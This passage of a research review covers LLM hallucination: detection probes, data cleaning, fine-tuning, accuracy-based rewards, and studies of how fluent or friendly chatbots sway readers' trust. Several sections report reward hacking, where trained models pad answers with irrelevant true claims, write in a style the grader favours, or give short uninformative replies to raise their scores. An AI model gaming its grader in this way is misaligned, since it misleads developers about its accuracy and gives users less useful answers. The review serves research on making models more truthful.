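| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

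Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. These errors have almost no entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the wrong answers look more certain. Probes detect these errors better, but when the researchers trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its average score for these errors dropped to 0.75.

The last row of the table shows Tan and colleagues' remedy. A second model reads the first model's answer, a probe on each model scores it, and a program takes a weighted average of the two scores. This helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one.

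A larger second model improved detection more. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B on one question set, adding a probe on a model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while adding one on Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The best weighting in the second case gave the larger model 85%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a better-informed model check a weaker one, which isn't possible for the strongest models.

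Claim checking can catch an error, however often the model repeats it, by comparing the claim with an outside source. This works only if the source covers the claim and the model making the comparison reads the source correctly.

### Cleaner data and familiar facts

Developers remove duplicates and unreliable pages from the training text before pretraining. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of research from 2020 to 2025, lists this as a way to prevent hallucination. The main figure it gives is that removing duplicates reduced the share of memorized text in a model's output from 1.926% to 0.189%, but a model that copies less isn't necessarily more truthful.

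Filtering out false text should reduce copied misconceptions, but it can't supply missing facts. Removing duplicates could even increase errors in some cases. If a fact appears in ten copies of one article, removing nine leaves it in the training data only once.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not already know can cause hallucinations. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues sorted factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on questions about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the added errors, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

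A likely explanation is that such examples teach a habit as well as a fact. If a model has never seen Ana Ruiz's birthday and developers train it to answer "12 May", it also learns to give dates it has no basis for. In support of this, Katie Kang and colleagues found that models' answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning examples.

Developers can avoid training a model on unfamiliar facts by fine-tuning it on its own best answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times and kept the answer with the highest share of supported claims. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model's average share of supported claims on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*,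 tried nearly the same method with Qwen3-8B, and the model's share of false claims fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. Meta's fine-tuning also taught Llama to reason before answering, which Qwen3 could already do, so some of Llama's improvement may have come from reasoning.

### Rewarding factual accuracy

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may not improve factual accuracy and may even reduce it. On six tests used at Meta, 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's answers were supported, compared with 44.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. R1 also stated fewer correct facts per answer. Several research groups have therefore tried rewarding accuracy directly, using a grader that checks each answer for false statements.

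Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model judges whether the answer is better than one from the original model, which is meant to keep answers relevant. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.1 8B with different parts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original's.

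| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the worst answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

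Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward. A grader compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 1 point if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They compared this binary reward with other kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of the replies.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
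|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward based on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies and which other researchers used against language switching, helped only a little. The reward for general quality made long answers less accurate, which suggests that judges prefer detailed answers even when some details are false.

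The binary reward didn't give the model new knowledge. When the researchers told it to guess if it was unsure, it answered 20.6% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 20.2% before training. When it was allowed to decline, it declined 55.2% of the same questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The largest improvement came in a task where the model had a source to work from. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about long records of users' behavior. It was trained with a reward that penalized made-up events, omissions, wrong times and faulty reasoning. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Missing or incomplete answers increased slightly. Everything the model needed was in the records, so the result doesn't show that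 a similar reward would work as well for questions about the world.

### Graders that can be misled

A model trained on a grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried having the grader rate accuracy from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in a style the grader scored higher. When the reward was based on the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model wrote correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

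A reward based on the percentage of false claims in an answer is easy to manipulate. If two of an answer's ten claims are false, adding ten obvious truths lowers the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that simple penalties based on such a rate invite reward hacking in long answers. It instead gives claims different weights and varies the size of the penalty according to how well the answer does its medical task.

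The binary reward removes the incentive for padding, since a single contradicted claim reduces the reward to zero. But a response containing an invented detail can still receive the full reward if none of the retrieved pages mention that detail.

Evaluation has a similar problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, although they ran it with a different model for each. They acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks, and that they did not have people check the results because checking a single long answer by hand costs an estimated $4.

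### Answers that say less

A model can also avoid errors by making fewer claims. After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The training penalized the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model earned the reward with short, uninformative answers.

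Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a larger trade-off. They used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to draft a checklist for each question, listing the points a good answer should cover. They then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. An answer counted as fully supported only if it had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. The last two columns show results on tasks unlike the training questions. One is CL-bench, a test that also uses checklists. The other is creative writing, where the figure is how often a judge preferred the model's text to another model's.

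| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions called for. The combined reward in the last row gives half its weight to support, 40% to the checklist and 10% to relevance. Because it adds these parts, an answer with one unsupported sentence still gets some reward for its content. The combined reward improved every measure, but its gain in support was less than a third of the gain from rewarding support alone.

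This reward for support is also all-or-nothing, but it removed useful content and the binary reward didn't. This may be because it penalized unsupported claims as well as claims that a source contradicted. Training this way encourages a model to leave out true statements that the grader might be unable to confirm.

### Other subjects and other models

The same table shows that training for accuracy can make models worse at other tasks. With the reward for support alone, Qwen3-4B's success rate in creative writing fell by about half, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on CL-bench fell from 6.4% to 1.7%. The combined reward avoided these drops in both models. But none of the rewards helped when the models wrote biographies from memory. Almost no answers were fully supported before or after training, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited knowledge of the people.

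Results also vary between models. When Luo and colleagues repeated the training, Llama 3.1 8B's average VeriScore rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either the VeriScore reward or the binary reward. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with the binary one. This is hard to reconcile with the large improvement that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for the same model. The choice of score can't easily explain the difference, because VeriScore should rise if a model drops false claims and keeps the correct ones. Luo and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and the training questions differed, so neither result is enough to establish how reliable the binary reward is.

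### Using detection while the model answers

Luo and colleagues' method lets a model include doubtful facts in its reasoning without repeating them in its answer. To create training examples, a program checks each step of a model's reasoning with web searches and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that rests on an unreliable step. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and answer accordingly, so it doesn't need web searches after training.

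This training raised Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6. The first stage alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.5 to 71.8. A method that made Qwen3-8B decline whole questions when unsure reduced its score to 30.2, because declining also discards the useful parts that a long answer usually contains.

Probes can play a similar role. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one set of probes to find doubtful claims in answers from Gemma 3 12B. The model then chose whether to keep, withdraw or correct each claim. Other probes graded these choices, and the grades served as its reward. Grading with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each choice with web search. The grading probes read the original model's activations rather than those of the model being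 trained, which presumably makes it harder for the model to earn rewards by changing its activations.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the text that followed more accurate. Another 13 came from withdrawing or correcting false claims, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own. When the same probes monitored the original model, without any of this training, and its corrections went into the answer, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

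## Fluent wording and readers' trust

Some false claims get past every detector, leaving readers to notice them. Readers judge claims partly by the quality of the writing. In a 2005 experiment with an invented online shop, Andrea Everard and Dennis Galletta found that language errors and other flaws on the site lowered people's opinion of the shop and their trust in it.

With human authors, this is a sensible rule. Someone who proofreads a text has probably checked the dates too. Suppose careful writers produce half of a pile of 200 articles and careless writers the other half:

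| Writers | Articles | With typos | With a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| Careless | 100 | 60% | 30% |

If typos and false dates are otherwise unrelated, 26% of the articles with typos contain a false date, compared with 13% of the clean ones. If a program then corrects every typo but leaves the dates alone, all 200 articles look clean, and 17.5% of them contain a false date. Clean writing is now a weaker sign of accuracy, even though the articles are as accurate as before.

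Training on text teaches a chatbot grammar much more reliably than it teaches facts, so its sentences are equally grammatical whether a date it gives is right or wrong.

Readers can still learn something from grammar when they compare chatbots or languages. Ungrammatical Tulu suggests that a model was trained on little Tulu text and may lack other information found in Tulu sources. The models in the climate test were also less accurate in Swahili than in English. But grammar hardly varies among a single current chatbot's English replies, so readers can't use it to pick out the false ones.

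Readers can also ask who is speaking and why. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. One such strategy is to look for a motive. *New sources of inaccuracy* explains that researchers usually trace human misinformation to bias, motivated reasoning or an intention to deceive, whereas a chatbot's errors come from predicting likely words. Readers who look for a motive to lie behind those errors therefore won't find one.

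### Eloquent and friendly replies

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested how much fluent wording can make up for false content. In their experiment, which the university announced in November 2026, people rated chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* that varied in fluency and in how much the chatbot had made up. All the raters had passed a quiz on the subject, so they had a fair chance of noticing what was made up. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that answered correctly.

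The raters may still have noticed the errors. Suppose a curt, correct conversation gets 5 points, fluency adds one and fabrication takes one away. The fluent, false conversation then also gets 5, even though the raters marked it down for the fabrications. The scores would also tie if neither fluency nor accuracy affected them. Distinguishing these cases requires ratings for fluent, correct conversations and curt, false ones. According to the university's headline, fluent language explains the result, which fits the first explanation. Curt replies can also be grammatical, so the experiment is about style more than grammar.

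At Penn State, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A chatty style makes people less likely to have this assumption in mind, so they trust the chatbot more.

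The conversational format may matter even when no AI is involved. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false texts about health. One of the false texts promoted drinking urine as a therapy. Each participant saw all four texts as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT or as posts in a discussion forum, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5:

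| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format did not significantly affect how credible true texts seemed, but false texts seemed more credible as a conversation with ChatGPT and most credible as a forum post. However, the average rating for false texts stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so most participants were probably not convinced. The formats also looked different, since the article had a photograph and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise. The username may explain part of the forum post's higher rating.

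*Towards the Dark Side of AI Adoption* (Pan and Pawlik, 2023), an older experiment, compared the two designs that Britz wrote about. People saw car recommendations, with or without errors, from either a retrieval-based or a generative chatbot. They were less likely to notice the errors when the chatbot was generative, and they considered it more competent, which increased their trust. Britz had worried instead that a generative chatbot's mistakes would drive users away. Grammar alone probably can't explain the difference between the chatbots, since a retrieval-based chatbot's stored responses are normally grammatical too. A reply composed for the user's question may seem more competent than a stock response.

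### Who checks an answer

Readers who can't judge an answer by its wording can check it against other sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied who does this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use a search button, other websites or other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' own accounts.

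Most participants either checked every answer on a website that wasn't an AI tool or checked none that way. Of the participants, 82 (41%) consulted at least one such site for each of the six questions, 63 (32%) never did, and only 54 did so for some questions. They were about as likely to check a wrong answer as a right one, so they were evidently not picking out the answers that most needed checking. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from links the chatbot had provided.

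Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of who checked. For someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average, the odds of opening a non-AI website were about 15 times lower than for someone with average trust. But the researchers measured trust after the six questions, so people who checked and found errors may have trusted chatbots less as a result.

Participants who opened more non-AI websites to check answers weren't more accurate either. This may be because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, they asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranks Venezuela higher, as the chatbot did when it was wrong. The researchers first planned to use questions that earlier models got wrong, but found that current models could answer most of them. A quick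 search would presumably work better for a question such as when Darwin published his book.

People who consulted more AI sources, such as a second chatbot, answered more questions correctly, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check answers. But in their analysis, the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of people who use several AI tools rather than from the checking itself.

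Half of the study tested friendliness by comparing a neutral chatbot with a warm version that gave the same answer with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was nearly the same size and just missed significance, so warmth probably increases agreement in general, if it has an effect at all. Warmth didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because people who rejected its answer could still choose another wrong option. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm version), so the contrast was small.

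### One session and months of use

These experiments all show how people judge or use a few answers in one sitting. Because the researchers assigned the chatbot's style at random, they can attribute a difference in ratings to the style rather than to the sort of person who prefers it. But the ratings don't measure what people would decide to do, and someone who finds the claim about ginger fairly credible might still follow a doctor's advice.

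The exchanges were also artificial. Participants in the Penn State study had no illness that prompted their question, and those in the Polish study saw only screenshots. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, people watched or listened to what they believed was somebody else's conversation. The researchers expect the conversational format to have a stronger effect on people who take part, because the feeling of another person's presence accounts for some of the effect. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

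Over months of use, people might become more careful after catching a chatbot's errors, or get so many good answers that checking seems pointless. One participant in a study by Yazan and colleagues, who described using ChatGPT all day, said, "I kind of blindly trust it." In the same study, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (correlation 0.33). Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found no relationship between how often people used such models and how credible they found the ChatGPT conversations. Neither study followed participants over time, so neither can show whether habit creates trust.

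*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) followed only 67 people, for only a month. They judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI system and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the discussions, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy had fallen by 15.3%. A single session would have shown mainly the benefit. The study tested how well people detect fake news, not how well they catch a chatbot's errors, but it gives a reason not to assume that short-term results will last.

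### Disclaimers, expressed doubt and checking tools

The easiest remedy is a general disclaimer, such as a note under every reply that the chatbot can make mistakes. But it appears under true and false replies alike, so, like good grammar, it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Most of the tests had discouraging results. In the Penn State study, a small warning icon did not lower trust. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI-generated answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Disclaimers and cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. This is a problem because a real source may not support the claim attached to it, as HalluHard showed. Participants were more willing to verify answers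 they already doubted, and fluent wording gives readers less reason to doubt an answer.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. A disclaimer had no effect. A more thorough advance warning about AI-generated information lowered people's trust in such information generally, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence, but only the advance warning and the correction together removed that influence entirely.

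Warnings worked better in one experiment. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning made people better at detecting the false answers and didn't significantly lower their ratings of the genuine ones. It may have helped that the participants had to rate how accurate each answer was. Someone who wants to finish a tax form has less reason to think about a warning.

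Expressed doubt can be more informative than a general disclaimer, because a chatbot can express it in only some answers. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are false, and the chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but" before 6 of those and 9 of the true ones. Then 40% of the doubtful answers are false, compared with about 5% of the rest. This works only if the chatbot can estimate its own chance of being right, which it also needs to do to abstain sensibly. If it writes "I'm not sure" before every answer, the phrase doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be false.

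In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 people who answered medical questions. When an AI system began with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. The phrases didn't eliminate the harm from wrong answers, and according to Yazan and colleagues, people who could use the AI were still less accurate overall than people who worked without it.

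A checking tool can provide evidence about the particular answer. Liao and Sundar compared four versions of their chatbot: one with no added feature, one with the warning icon, one with an optional button for checking the information, and one with a button users had to click before continuing. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who clicked by choice may have been more suspicious from the start, so the required button is the fairer test of the tool. Neither the university's report nor the published abstract gives separate results for the required button.

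The chatbot in that study also gave only wrong answers, so any drop in trust counted as an improvement, and a tool that cast doubt on everything would have done well. A better test would include correct answers and measure whether the tool raises trust in them. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, even when it was correct.

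A checking tool depends on the evidence it finds, and searching can mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. Checking also takes time, and nearly nine out of ten statements in conversations of this kind contain something worth checking. Users who have to click a button every time may start clicking without reading the result.

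Developers could reduce that burden by marking doubtful details, for example with probes like those of Obeso and colleagues, and putting a checking button only beside them. The markers would have to be accurate, because readers would probably trust every unmarked detail.
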